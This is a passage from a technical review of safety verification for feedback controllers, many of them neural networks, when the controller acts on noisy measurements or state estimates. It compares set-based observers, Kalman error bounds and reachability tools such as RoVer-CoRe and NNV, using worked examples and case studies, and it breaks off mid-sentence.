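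The constrained zonotopes gave the tightest bounds, but extracting the range of a variable took another 492 milliseconds per step, almost 50 times the time available, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for ordinary zonotopes. Even the narrowest guaranteed interval for the side slip angle had a typical half-width of 0.139 radians, or about 8 degrees, so none of these bounds could be used to certify a controller that tolerates only 5 degrees of error.

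### Guaranteed estimates for nonlinear plants

If the plant is nonlinear, the estimator usually cannot compute the predicted set exactly. Many methods linearise f around the centre of the current set, then add a second set that contains the linearisation error. They compute this second set from bounds on the second derivatives of f. The error grows with the square of the current set's size, so doubling the current set's width makes the added set about four times as wide. The estimated set keeps growing if the readings do not shrink it quickly enough.

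*A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) tested 14 estimators for 100 steps on each of two kinds of system: the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with adjustable nonlinearity, and a chain of connected water tanks.

| System | State variables | Estimators that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, weakly nonlinear | 2 | 14 of 14 |
| Oscillator, strongly nonlinear | 2 | 10 of 14 |
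| 6 tanks | 6 | 12 of 14 |
| 30 tanks | 30 | 3 of 14 |

With 30 tanks, some estimators failed because they needed too much computation. Two of them enumerate the corners of a box, and a box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners. Others failed because their sets grew to include negative water levels, for which the square root in the flow equation is undefined. None of these estimators gave a false bound, but a controller that depended on them would have had no bound.

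Set shapes that did well on one system often did badly on another. The ellipsoidal estimator was the tightest on the weakly nonlinear oscillator but failed on the strongly nonlinear one. *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019) reported that, on one nonlinear example, its constrained zonotopes had on average 51.4% of the radius of the corresponding zonotopes. In Holzinger and Althoff's tests, the same method gave intervals about 40% narrower than a comparable zonotope method on the six tanks, but more than twice as wide on the strongly nonlinear oscillator.

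The tightest estimator on the 30 tanks stores only an interval for each variable. It cuts each variable's range into five slabs, predicts each slab separately and recombines the results. Its intervals averaged 0.31 wide, narrower than the 0.4 that a single reading with an error of up to 0.2 would give. Each step took 326 milliseconds, within the system's 500-millisecond time step. One of the other two estimators that finished took 1,256 milliseconds per step, too slow to run in real time.

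### Observers with a proved error bound

A safety proof does not always need a new set at every step. It can also use a formula that limits the error in advance. An observer is input-to-state stable if

‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x̂(0)‖, t) + η(w̄)

where w̄ bounds the disturbance and the sensor noise. The term β decays to zero with time, and η is zero if there is no noise. The observer with L = 1 in the one-dimensional example satisfies |e_k| ≤ 0.2ᵏ|e₀| + 0.125 after k steps.

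Agrawal and Panagou also define a wider class, bounded-error observers. At each time, such an observer only has to give a bounded set that contains the true state, provided that the initial state was in a given set around the first estimate. This bounded set can have any shape and can grow over time. Set-membership estimators belong to this class.

A formula that bounds the error can be very loose at the start. For the double integrator in their simulation, Agrawal and Panagou bound the error by √(λ_max/λ_min)·δ·e^(−θt), where δ bounds the initial error, θ is the observer's guaranteed convergence rate, and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix that depends on θ. The bound starts at 2.6δ for θ = 1 and at about 20δ for θ = 10. It starts higher for the faster observer because that observer's error may peak, as described in the previous section.

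An H-infinity filter has a different kind of guarantee. Its design minimises the factor γ in

Σ‖e‖² ≤ γ² Σ(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²)

for an initial error of zero, where the sums run over time. The inequality needs no assumption about how the noise is distributed, but it limits the total squared error rather than the largest one. In the one-dimensional example, L = 1.2 gives γ = 1.2. If the noise has size 0.1 for 100 steps, its squares add up to 1, and the inequality alone would permit a single error of 1.2, ten times the hard bound. To get hard bounds, the last estimator in the car comparison takes its gain from an H-infinity design and then propagates sets with it.

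A neural network can replace the gain. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Observer with Lyapunov Stability Guarantee for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, study linear plants with the observer

dx̂/dt = A x̂ + B u + π(y − C x̂)

where the network π computes the correction from the innovation. Their proof replaces each activation function σ by a sector condition, (σ(s) − αs)(βs − σ(s)) ≥ 0, so the function's graph lies between two lines through the origin with slopes α and β. For a ReLU the slopes are 0 and 1. A solver then looks for a matrix P such that the Lyapunov function eᵀPe falls for every set of activation functions within these sectors. If it finds one, the error decays exponentially:

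‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖ ≤ M e^(−κt) (‖x(0)‖ + ‖x̂(0)‖)

This result assumes an exact linear plant without noise. The bound depends on the sizes of the initial state and initial estimate rather than their difference, so it is positive even when the initial estimate is perfect. For plants with unknown dynamics, Chen and colleagues multiply the innovation by a large gain and prove that the error approaches zero as this gain goes to infinity. Like the high-gain observers in the previous section, this design assumes exact measurements and would amplify any sensor noise.

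Chen and colleagues also simulated a linear model of the X-29A aircraft with noise in both the motion and the measurements. Plots show their neural observers and a Kalman filter all following the state closely, but the paper gives no error values. Chen and colleagues call the matrix test overly conservative because a network that failed it also followed the state closely.

Sector conditions can also give a hard bound when there is noise. Suppose a network replaces the gain of 1.2 in the one-dimensional example, and its output always lies between 1.0 and 1.4 times the innovation. The next error is then at most 0.2|e| + 0.14, which gives a hard bound of 0.175 instead of 0.12. A network verifier can find such slopes for a small network.

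### What a Kalman covariance bounds

A Kalman filter chooses its gain from the variance of the noise, not from its limits. The covariance P of its prediction error settles at a solution of the Riccati equation, given for instance in *Robust Extended Kalman Filtering for Systems with Measurement Outliers* (2019):

P = A P Aᵀ + Q − A P Cᵀ (C P Cᵀ + R)⁻¹ C P Aᵀ

where Q and R are the covariances of the disturbance and the sensor noise. Suppose the noise in the one-dimensional example stays within ±0.1 and has a standard deviation of 0.05, so R = 0.0025 and Q = 0. The positive solution is P = 0.44R = 0.0011. The predictor's gain is 1.2P/(P + R) = 0.367, and the error has a standard deviation of √0.0011 = 0.0332. Three standard deviations, the common three-sigma figure, come to 0.0995.

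In steady state this filter is a linear observer with L = 0.367, so the recursion also gives it a hard bound of 0.0367/(1 − 0.833) = 0.22. Compared with L = 1.2, the Kalman gain reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.06 to 0.033 but raises the hard bound from 0.12 to 0.22. The filter averages over more readings, which helps if their errors are independent but not if they all have the same sign.

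The choice of bound decides which of the controllers from the previous section pass:

| Controller gain k | Tolerated error | Three-sigma figure, 0.0995 | Hard bound for L = 1.2, 0.12 | Hard bound for the Kalman gain, 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | passes | passes | passes |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | passes | passes | passes |
| 2.0 | 0.10 | passes | fails | fails |

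The controller with k = 2 would pass under the three-sigma figure but fails under both hard bounds. With L = 1.2, noise of size 0.1 that alternates in sign drives the state from zero to beyond 1 in nine steps. With the Kalman gain, four consecutive readings that are 0.1 too low raise the error from zero to 0.114. If the controller takes over at that moment with the state at −1, the next state is 1.03. Once the loop is running, some combinations of state and error may be unreachable, but an error bound alone is not enough to rule them out.

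If the noise is Gaussian, the error exceeds three standard deviations 0.27% of the time. But the noise in this example cannot be Gaussian, because Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would exceed 0.1 in 4.6% of readings. For other distributions, if only the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the error exceeds three standard deviations at most one time in nine. It guarantees a probability of at most 1% only at ten standard deviations, or 0.33, which is more than the hard bound.

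Even the variance is correct only if the sensor errors average zero and are uncorrelated from one reading to the next. If the sensor always reads 0.05 too high, the estimation error averages 0.11 in magnitude, which is already more than the three-sigma figure.

With several state variables, the covariance P defines a confidence ellipsoid, the set of errors e with eᵀP⁻¹e ≤ c. If the errors are Gaussian, eᵀP⁻¹e has a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are state variables. The ellipsoid with c = 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations, contains 99.7% of errors in one dimension but only 83% in six. Reaching 99.7% in six dimensions requires c of about 20, or 4.5 standard deviations.

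Engineers call a filter consistent if its actual errors match its covariance. In simulation, where the true state is available, they check whether the average of eᵀP⁻¹e equals the number of state variables. On a deployed machine they can similarly check the innovations, which should average zero and have covariance CPCᵀ + R. In the example, the innovation should have a standard deviation of 0.06. A constant sensor bias of 0.02 would shift the innovation's mean by 0.024 and raise its average square by 16%, an increase that takes roughly 300 readings to distinguish from chance. The check can reveal a wrong noise model, but only after the controller has been acting on the faulty estimates.

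### Why the extended filter has no general guarantee

Karvonen and Särkkä (2016), in *Fourier–Hermite Series for Stochastic Stability Analysis of Non-Linear Kalman Filters*, note that the matrix P in the extended Kalman filter and similar filters is not the real error covariance. Because the extended filter linearises around its estimate, P can be far too small if the estimate is far off.

*The Convergence of the Extended Kalman Filter* (Krener, 2002) gives an example with one state variable and no noise. The plant is ẋ = x(1 − x²), with stable equilibria at 1 and −1, and the sensor is y = x² − x/2. If the true state is 1, the sensor reads 0.5, the same as it would at −0.5. When the estimate is −0.5, the innovation is therefore zero, so the filter makes no correction and the model moves the estimate down towards −1. If the first estimate is −0.5 or below, the estimate never rises above −0.5,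 and the error never falls below 1.5.

The designer of this filter also chooses a matrix G, which sets the disturbance the filter assumes. For G = 0.1, the filter's equations give an estimate that settles near −1 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The actual error is 2, or 40 standard deviations.

Krener proves that the error decays exponentially under certain conditions. The system has to be uniformly observable for any input, which is a stronger requirement than observability and one that the example doesn't meet. The functions in the model need bounded second derivatives, and the initial error has to be small enough. The proof tracks the quantity eᵀP⁻¹e. The filter's corrections reduce it at a rate proportional to |e|², while the linearisation error can increase it at a rate proportional to |e|³, so the reduction is certain to outweigh the increase only when the error is small. The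 theorem also assumes no noise.

Other theorems allow noise but are also local. Reif, Günther and colleagues proved in *Stochastic stability of the discrete-time extended Kalman filter* (1999) that the error stays bounded if the system satisfies an observability condition and both the initial error and the noise are small enough. Their continuous-time version, *Stochastic stability of the continuous-time extended Kalman filter* (2000), includes simulations in which the error stays bounded and others in which it doesn't. *Stochastic stability of the extended kalman filter with intermittent observations* extends the result to sensors that sometimes deliver no reading. *Convergence of the extended Kalman filter with small and state-dependent noise* (2025) shows that the effect of the initial error dies out exponentially if the noise is small and the model's derivatives are bounded.

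These theorems are hard to use in a safety proof. Karvonen and Särkkä write that the assumptions behind the earlier mean-square bounds can rarely be verified, and that in practice engineers can assess stability only after running the filter. Karvonen, Bonnabel and colleagues (2018) cover a broad class of nonlinear filters with linear measurements, but also rely on strong assumptions. The theorems may also be far too pessimistic. *Inverse Extended Kalman Filter* (2022) notes that one well-known guarantee fails if the error exceeds the guarantee's limit even once, although in practice the filter remained stable for much larger errors.

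Most of these results bound the mean squared error, but this does not bound the error on any single run. For a linear Kalman filter with Gaussian noise, the mean squared error is constant in steady state, yet the error will exceed any fixed level if the run is long enough. Several papers claimed that the standard stability lemma also guarantees bounded error on almost every run, but Karvonen and Särkkä note that this is not strictly true.

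*Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2021) derives a bound of the kind that a safety proof needs. For any chosen confidence level, it gives an interval that contains the largest error of the run with that probability. Besides a small initial error and little noise, the bound requires the system to be uniformly detectable. In Krener's formulation, there has to be a bounded matrix function Λ(x) and a positive α such that, for every vector ξ,

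ξᵀ(∂f/∂x + Λ(x)C) ξ ≤ −α|ξ|²

Krener shows that some observable linear systems fail this test. The drone with a rangefinder fails it too, because the left side is zero for a pure velocity error, whatever Λ is.

The filter can also be modified to compute a bound on its own error. *An Extended Kalman Filter with a Computed Mean Square Error Bound* (2014) calculates a guaranteed bound on the mean squared error from limits on how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the error exceeds ten times the square root of this bound is at most 1% at any given time.

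In their simulation of a planar quadrotor, Agrawal and Panagou used a deterministic extended Kalman filter. It assumes bounded disturbances and noise and computes the size of an error ellipsoid from those bounds. The proof behind it requires P to stay between two positive limits. For the flight experiment described in the previous section, they used an ordinary extended Kalman filter and assumed that the true state lay within its 99.8% confidence interval. Their safety theorem requires a set that always contains the true state, so it applies to the flight only if that assumption held throughout.

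## How is measurement noise entered into a reachability proof as a set of inputs?

A reachability proof can treat sensor noise in the same way as gusts, as an unknown input that may take any value in a known set. If the controller acts on the raw measurement, the set of possible next states is

X⁺ = { f(x, π(h(x) + v), w) : x in X, v in V, w in W }

where X contains the possible current states, V the permitted noises and W the permitted disturbances. The noise can take a new value at every step. A true-state proof computes the same set with h(x) = x and no noise. If the controller acts on an estimate, it reads x̂ instead of h(x) + v, and a hard bound on the estimation error takes the place of V.

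### One step by hand

Take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u from the earlier sections with the controller gain 0.4. The controller now reads x + v, with |v| ≤ 0.1, so

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.4(x + v)

Suppose x is between 0.5 and 0.7. The simplest calculation bounds the command first. The reading is between 0.4 and 0.8, so the command is between −0.32 and −0.16. Without control, the next state would be between 0.60 and 0.84. Adding the two intervals gives a next state between 0.28 and 0.68.

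This result is sound but too wide. Its lower end combines the state 0.5 with the command for a reading of 0.8, although a state of 0.5 cannot produce a reading above 0.6. Collecting the terms in x first gives x⁺ = 0.8x − 0.4v, which keeps the link between the state and the command. This gives the exact range for the next state, 0.36 to 0.60.

| Calculation | No noise | Noise up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
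| Link between state and command kept | 0.40 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Command bounded separately | 0.32 to 0.64 | 0.28 to 0.68 |

In this step, noise widens the interval by 0.08, while losing the link widens it by 0.16. Each time the calculation is repeated, a half-width of r becomes 0.8r + 0.04 with the link and 1.6r + 0.04 without it. The half-width levels off at 0.2 with the link but grows without limit otherwise. After four steps without the link, the computed interval runs from −0.78 to 1.27, crossing the safety limit of 1 even though the real state cannot. Removing the noise delays this inconclusive result by only one step, so the sensor is not its main cause.

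### Keeping the link through a neural network

A neural network is nonlinear, so the terms in x cannot be collected directly. Everett and colleagues solve this with the linear bound propagation described in the first section. Their plant is linear, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c + w, and the network receives y = C′x + v, where every entry of v stays within known limits. Each step of the analysis has four parts.

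1. Find all readings the network could receive. If the sensors measure the state directly, this means widening the box of states by the noise limits on every side.
2. Compute two linear functions that enclose the network's output for every reading in this region: Φy + β ≤ π(y) ≤ Ψy + α.
3. Pick a direction a in which to bound the next state, for instance its first coordinate. For each command, use the upper function if a larger command moves the state further along a, and the lower function otherwise. The combined function is Υy + Γ.
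4. Replace y by C′x + v and collect the terms.

The result is

a·x⁺ ≤ a(A + BΥC′)x + aBΥv + a(BΓ + c + w)

The first term captures how the command depends on the state, because it combines the network's linear bound with the plant's matrix. The noise has its own term, so the worst value of each noise entry is its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. A linear program gives the largest value of the first term over X, or a short formula does if X is a box. Repeating the calculation for each direction gives a set that encloses the next states, and the following step starts from that set.

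For the one-dimensional controller, both linear functions equal −0.4y, so the method returns the exact interval. For a real network, the noise also widens the result by making the linear bounds less tight. Suppose a neuron with the ReLU function max(0, z) has inputs between 0.05 and 0.25 for the exact readings. The function is a straight line over this range, so the linear bounds are exact. If noise widens the range to −0.05 to 0.35, the range includes the kink at zero, and the upper line lies up to 0.044 above the function.

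Everett and colleagues measured how much losing the link enlarges the computed sets for a double integrator with a small neural controller and no noise. They compared the area of each computed set with that of the smallest box around simulated states. An excess of 0 means the areas are equal, and an excess of 1 means the computed set is twice as large.

| Method | Network and plant analysed | Time (s) | Excess area |
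|---|---|---|---|
| Command bounds from linear propagation | separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Command bounds from intervals and simulation | separately | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Everett and colleagues' method | together | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| The same, initial set cut into 16 cells | together | 0.263 | 34 |
| Semidefinite programming | together | 42.57 | 207 |
| The same, initial set cut into 16 cells | together | 670.26 | 12 |

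Cutting the initial set into cells tightens the linear bounds, as in branch-and-bound, and restores part of the link between state and command if a tool has bounded the command separately. In the one-dimensional example, analysing the states from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.7 separately narrows the result from between 0.28 and 0.68 to between 0.32 and 0.64. Smaller cells do not reduce the noise, so even if the state is known exactly, the network's input still ranges over the whole noise box. The analysis can cut that box too, but with six sensors, splitting each noise interval in half multiplies the work of a step by 64.

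### The noisy quadrotor

Everett and colleagues tested the method with noise on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They trained it to imitate a model predictive controller, which plans a short trajectory at every step and carries out only the first part. Each of the six sensor readings could be wrong by up to 0.001, and the disturbance on each state variable was at most 0.005. The analysis covered 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight.

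Computing all 12 sets took 0.11 seconds. The conference version, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), took 4.89 seconds because it solved linear programs instead of using the formula for boxes. In plots, the sets closely enclose the simulated states with and without noise, but neither version reports how much the noise widened the sets.

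This is an easy case for output feedback because each of the six state variables has its own sensor, so the controller needs no estimator. If the units are metres and seconds, the velocity readings are accurate to within one millimetre per second, whereas the best observer in the previous section's drone example had a guaranteed accuracy of only 0.57 metres per second. The reachability guarantee applies only to a discretised model of the quadrotor, which Everett and colleagues obtained by Euler integration, and not to its continuous motion.

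The boxes become looser over a longer flight because each step discards information about how errors in different state variables are related. Suppose a plant only rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step. A square of states keeps its size, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the analysis draws a new box around the rotated old one at every step, the box is 32 times as wide after ten steps. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Everett and colleagues listed the growth of such errors over many steps as an open problem.

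*Closing the Loop*, a recent tool named in the first section, reduces the wrapping effect by treating the whole time horizon as one formula. It builds a graph whose inputs are the initial state and one disturbance per step, so bounds on later states can still be written in terms of the initial state. Sensor noise would fit as another input at each step, but the published version adds disturbances only to the plant.

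### Sensor noise in current tools and benchmarks

Although the 2021 method already handled sensor noise, the standard benchmarks do not include it. The annual ARCH competition compares reachability tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describe the two latest rounds for neural controllers. Both define the task as verifying a loop in which a network receives the plant's state. The two rounds used the same 12 benchmarks, none of which adds noise to the network's input.

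The only bounded error is a disturbance of at most 0.0001 on the acceleration of a simple car model. In the cruise-control benchmark, the network reads the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the two cars' relative speed instead of the full state, but all three values are exact.

Adding realistic noise could make these problems much harder. In the car benchmark, each position coordinate starts in an interval only 0.05 wide. A position sensor with errors of up to ±0.05 would triple the width of the range of possible readings at the first step. It would also add noise at every later step, even if the controller had brought the possible states closer together.

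Some of the noise-free problems are already too hard for current tools. CORA, one of the four tools in the 2026 round, could not verify a controller for docking two spacecraft because the computed sets grew too large, although simulated runs looked stable. It verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart only after its developers shrank the initial set to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

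One benchmark suggests that the way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. In it, two networks steer a robot around an obstacle. The developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. The benchmark contains no sensor noise, so this result doesn't establish how well either network would cope with it.

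Li and colleagues also assume that the network reads the true state, and set up reachability for x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). Their software bounds general formulas, so a user could add the measurement noise v as another input and analyse f(x, π(h(x) + v)).

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) allows for sensing error only in the initial state. Its tool assumes that the true initial state lies in a box around its estimate, then follows the box forward in time. In the one-dimensional example, an initial uncertainty of 0.1 shrinks toward zero if all later readings are exact, because each step multiplies it by 0.8. But if each step adds new noise of up to 0.1, the state may remain 0.2 from the target indefinitely. Using a larger initial set therefore can't account for noise during the run.

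### Working backwards from failure

A backward analysis, like the Hamilton-Jacobi method from the first section, starts from the failure states, so it does not require choosing a set of starting states. Forward analysis is still the dominant approach, which *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) attributes to the limited scalability of existing backward methods. Everett and colleagues also describe a backward method, but they assume perfect measurements and no disturbance for it.

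The one-dimensional example with gain 2.0 shows how a backward analysis can include estimation error. The next state is −0.8x plus an error term of magnitude at most 2ε, where the error bound ε is 0.2. The system fails when |x| > 1.

- One step before failure, the state must satisfy 0.8|x| + 0.4 > 1, so |x| is above 0.75.
- Two steps before, the error only has to bring the state into that region. This is possible if |x| is above 0.44.
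- With three steps left, the limit falls to 0.05.
- With four steps left, the error can bring every state into failure, including a state exactly at the target.

The true-state proof certifies the whole safe set, but the proof that allows for this error certifies no starting state for horizons of four steps or more.

Lin and colleagues do the same for continuous-time plants with several state variables in a framework called RoVer-CoRe. Ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes that a controller can choose the best command for the true state. RoVer-CoRe instead connects a fixed controller to the sensor and the estimator, so the combined system's only inputs are the disturbance d and the error e, both treated as adversarial.

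The calculation uses a function l(x), which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. The value V(x, t) is the smallest value of l that the worst error and disturbance can bring about between time t and the end of the horizon T. If V is positive, the system is safe from that state. V satisfies

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d)

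The Hamiltonian H is the rate at which V changes along the motion when the adversary makes the most harmful choice at each instant. The solver starts with the failure function at time T and works backwards on a grid of states. The states with V ≤ 0 at the initial time form the backward reachable tube.

Lin and colleagues assume that the estimate equals the true state plus a bounded error, x̂ = x + e. Their e has the opposite sign from the one in earlier sections, which makes no difference if the bounds are symmetric.

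Computing H is the hard part because the network can depend on e in a complicated way. For a simple controller, the worst error has an exact formula. For a controller stored as a table, the software can check every entry within the error box. Both methods also give the worst-case error signal, which an engineer can replay in simulation as a counterexample.

For a neural network, RoVer-CoRe uses a network verifier to compute lower and upper bounds on each command over all errors in the box, then lets the adversary choose any command between them. The computed H is never higher than the true one, so the analysis remains sound.

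RoVer-CoRe recomputes the command bounds for every state on the grid, which avoids the wide intervals that separate command bounds gave in the one-dimensional example. At x = 0.5, the reading is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next state is between 0.36 and 0.44. At x = 0.7, the next state is between 0.52 and 0.60. Together, the states from 0.5 to 0.7 lead to the exact range of 0.36 to 0.60.

For a controller with one command, an interval with tight limits contains only commands the network can produce, because a continuous network outputs every value between its smallest and largest. With several commands, the box formed by their limits may contain combinations that the network never produces. Lin and colleagues suggest using tighter shapes than boxes in that case, which requires more computation.

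### An aircraft that steers by camera

The first case study is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates two quantities from a wing-mounted camera: the sideways distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. A simple control law then sets the turning rate to

u = tan(−0.013 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline within 20 seconds. The tangent increases with its argument, so the worst error is always at a corner of the error box and H has an exact formula.

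Lin and colleagues sized the error box from data. They ran the vision network on test images from a flight simulator and chose boxes that contained different shares of the recorded errors. They call this share the coverage. Each analysis used about a million grid points and took at most 2 seconds. The analyses verified that starting on the centreline with no heading error was safe up to a coverage of 0.9968. At 0.997, it was no longer safe.

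A coverage of 0.9968 means that about one in 310 test images produced an error outside the box. This figure is not the probability that the aircraft stays on the runway, and the proof does not cover any run with even one such error.

A constant error is enough to put the aircraft in danger. If the heading estimate is always off by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the control law steers the aircraft towards a line 3.4 metres from the centreline, where the two terms inside the tangent cancel. This distance is the heading error times the ratio of the two gains, 0.44/0.013. Under a small-angle approximation, an error that varies in the worst possible way increases the distance by only about 1%, so the adversary in this proof gains little from varying the error. A visual network could make a nearly constant error if, for example, the lighting stayed the same.

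The ratio also explains one of the failures Lin and colleagues found when they tried other gains. Increasing the heading gain alone moves the final line farther from the centre, so the aircraft can drift off the runway while it is on course according to its estimates. Increasing the gain on sideways distance can make the aircraft overcorrect when the estimate of that distance is wrong. Lin and colleagues found gains between these extremes that are safe at a coverage of 0.997, where the original gains fail.

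### A rover whose error grows in the dark

In the second case study, a rover with a neural controller drives around obstacles at 1 metre per second during the lunar night and estimates its motion from camera images. After t seconds with its headlights off, each position estimate can be off by up to 0.1t metres and the heading estimate by up to 0.02t radians. Switching on the lights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

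Lin and colleagues analysed two controllers over a period of up to 5 seconds in the dark. One was a model predictive controller stored as a table, for which they computed H exactly. The other was a neural network they trained to imitate it. The verifier took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to bound the network's output at 100 million combinations of state and time. Solving for V then took about 20 seconds.

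Both controllers have starting states from which error can cause a collision. The network's unsafe set was larger at every time horizon. Lin and colleagues say this is because the network does not imitate the original controller perfectly and because the verifier's bounds are loose. They do not separate the two effects, so some of the states the analysis rejects for the network may be safe.

Random simulation missed many starting states from which RoVer-CoRe found a collision. The test simulated the table-based controller 10,000 times from each starting state on the grid, with errors drawn uniformly from the permitted range. More simulations would probably not have changed the result much, because the estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs.

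The one-dimensional example shows why simulations with random errors miss such failures. With gain 0.4 and noise of up to 0.1, a constant noise pushes the state towards a distance of 0.2 from the target. If the noise is instead uniform and independent at each step, positive and negative values mostly cancel, and the state has a standard deviation of only 0.038. The final states of 10,000 long random runs would probably all be within 0.15 of the target. Simulation can estimate how often random noise causes a failure, but it is a poor way to find the worst case.

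Lin and colleagues then used the analysis to decide when the rover needs its lights. They computed the states from which the rover could collide even with perfect estimates. For every other state, they computed how long it can drive in the dark before its growing estimation error could bring it into that set. The rover switches on its lights before this time runs out. In simulation, it avoided the obstacles from the same starting states that had previously led to collisions and still drove in the dark for long periods. With the neural controller, the lights came on slightly earlier.

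### How much the set-based analysis overstates the danger

Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV on the same neural controller and with the same errors. NNV is a widely used verification tool that propagates sets, and it was entered in the 2025 ARCH competition. The test was a simpler version of the rover problem with one round obstacle, a position error of up to 0.5 metres along each axis and a heading error of up to 0.1 radians. NNV propagated sets of states backwards in time from the obstacle. Each method's tube is meant to contain every unsafe state, so a smaller tube is better. The last column leaves out the obstacle, which has a volume of 19.7 and is part of both tubes.

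| Time horizon (s) | RoVer-CoRe volume (m²·rad) | NNV volume (m²·rad) | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 3.6 |

RoVer-CoRe's tubes were 1.86 to 3.17 times smaller than NNV's, and the ratio rose with the time horizon. The last column suggests that the ratio rose largely because the obstacle makes up a smaller part of the tubes at longer horizons. Excluding the obstacle, NNV's tube was already about four times as large after half a second, and this factor did not grow afterwards. Lin and colleagues instead attribute the rise to the wrapping effect, since NNV put a box around its set after every step.

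A version of NNV without the box at every step reduced the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04, so the boxes account for only part of the difference at that horizon. The number of sets in this version grew so quickly that longer horizons were infeasible.

The comparison covers one controller and one obstacle, so these ratios may not hold for other systems. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores and RoVer-CoRe took 27 seconds on a graphics processor, but the times are hard to compare because the hardware differed.

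A grid-based solver only approximates V, and Lin and colleagues do not bound the error, although they describe the results as sound. Near the edge of the tube, a small error could put an unsafe state on the safe side. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The rover has three variables, but the quadrotor in Everett and colleagues' test has six, so it would need a trillion grid points at 100 per variable. Their forward analysis took 0.11 seconds.

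### What a new worst-case error at every step leaves out

All these proofs assume that the noise or error can take any value within its limits at any time. This is sound if the limits are correct, but it can be far too pessimistic when real errors at successive moments are related. How pessimistic it is depends on the controller as well as the sensor. Suppose the sensor in the one-dimensional example has a constant but unknown bias of up to 0.1, and the controller has gain 2.0. The state then settles no more than 0.11 from the target. If the noise can change at every step, it can alternate in sign and push the state towards a distance of 1.0, which is exactly the safety limit. With gain 0.4, a constant bias is already the worst case, so letting the noise change does not increase the worst-case distance.

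A proof can represent a constant bias exactly by adding it as a state variable that never changes. The initial set then contains all possible biases, and each trajectory has one of them. If the error drifts slowly, the added variable can change by a limited amount per step. Both models give less pessimistic results than treating the error as independent noise, but they are sound only if the engineer can justify the limit on how fast the error changes.

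The assumption x̂ = x + e has a similar effect when the estimate comes from an observer. A large enough error box covers every possible error, but it leaves out the observer's memory, which limits how quickly the error can change. The two observers from the previous section show how much this can matter when the controller gain is 2.0:

| Observer gain | Hard bound on the error | Farthest state if any error in the box can occur at any step | Farthest state with the observer's own equation |
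|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.367 (Kalman gain) | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.24 |

Both rows assume that the state and the error start at zero. With gain 1.2, the observer's error depends only on the latest noise, so the box describes it exactly. The Kalman gain allows larger errors, but they change slowly, and the alternating errors that would harm this controller most cannot occur. An analysis based only on error boxes rejects both designs and ranks the Kalman gain as worse, although only the loop with the Kalman gain stays well within the safety limit of 1.

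The rover's error model has the same weakness. After five seconds in the dark, it allows the estimated position along an axis to be half a metre too far forward at one instant and half a metre too far back at the next. A position estimate made by adding up small movements between camera images would normally drift without such jumps.

RoVer-CoRe computes the limits on the command separately at each grid point, so the error box could be larger where the sensor is less accurate, such as in a shaded part of the route, without adding any state variables. Ruling out the jumps would take more computation, because the analysis would have to track the rover's three estimation errors alongside its three state variables. With 100 grid points for each, the grid would grow from a million points to a trillion.

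## How can a controller and its observer be verified as one system?

The error-box analysis in the previous section rejected a safe loop because it left out the observer's memory. A proof can include that memory by treating the plant and the observer as one system whose state is the pair (x, e) of the true state and the estimation error. Such a proof needs no separate error bound because it tracks the error along with the state at each step.

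Take the one-dimensional plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u again, with controller gain 0.4, observer gain 1 and exact measurements. The pair follows

x⁺ = 0.8x + 0.4e
e⁺ = 0.2e

A joint Lyapunov function for this loop is V(x, e) = x² + e². After one step, V becomes 0.64x² + 0.64xe + 0.2e², which is never more than 81% of its previous value, so the state and the error both converge to zero from every starting pair. The function x² alone would not work because it can increase. If the state starts at the target with an error of 1, the state moves away to 0.4. V still falls, from 1 to 0.2, because the error shrinks by more than the state grows.

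### A loop with two neural networks

Yang and colleagues gave the first proofs of this kind for nonlinear plants in which both the controller and the observer are neural networks. Their observer copies the plant's model, as a Luenberger observer does, but a network φ replaces the gain:

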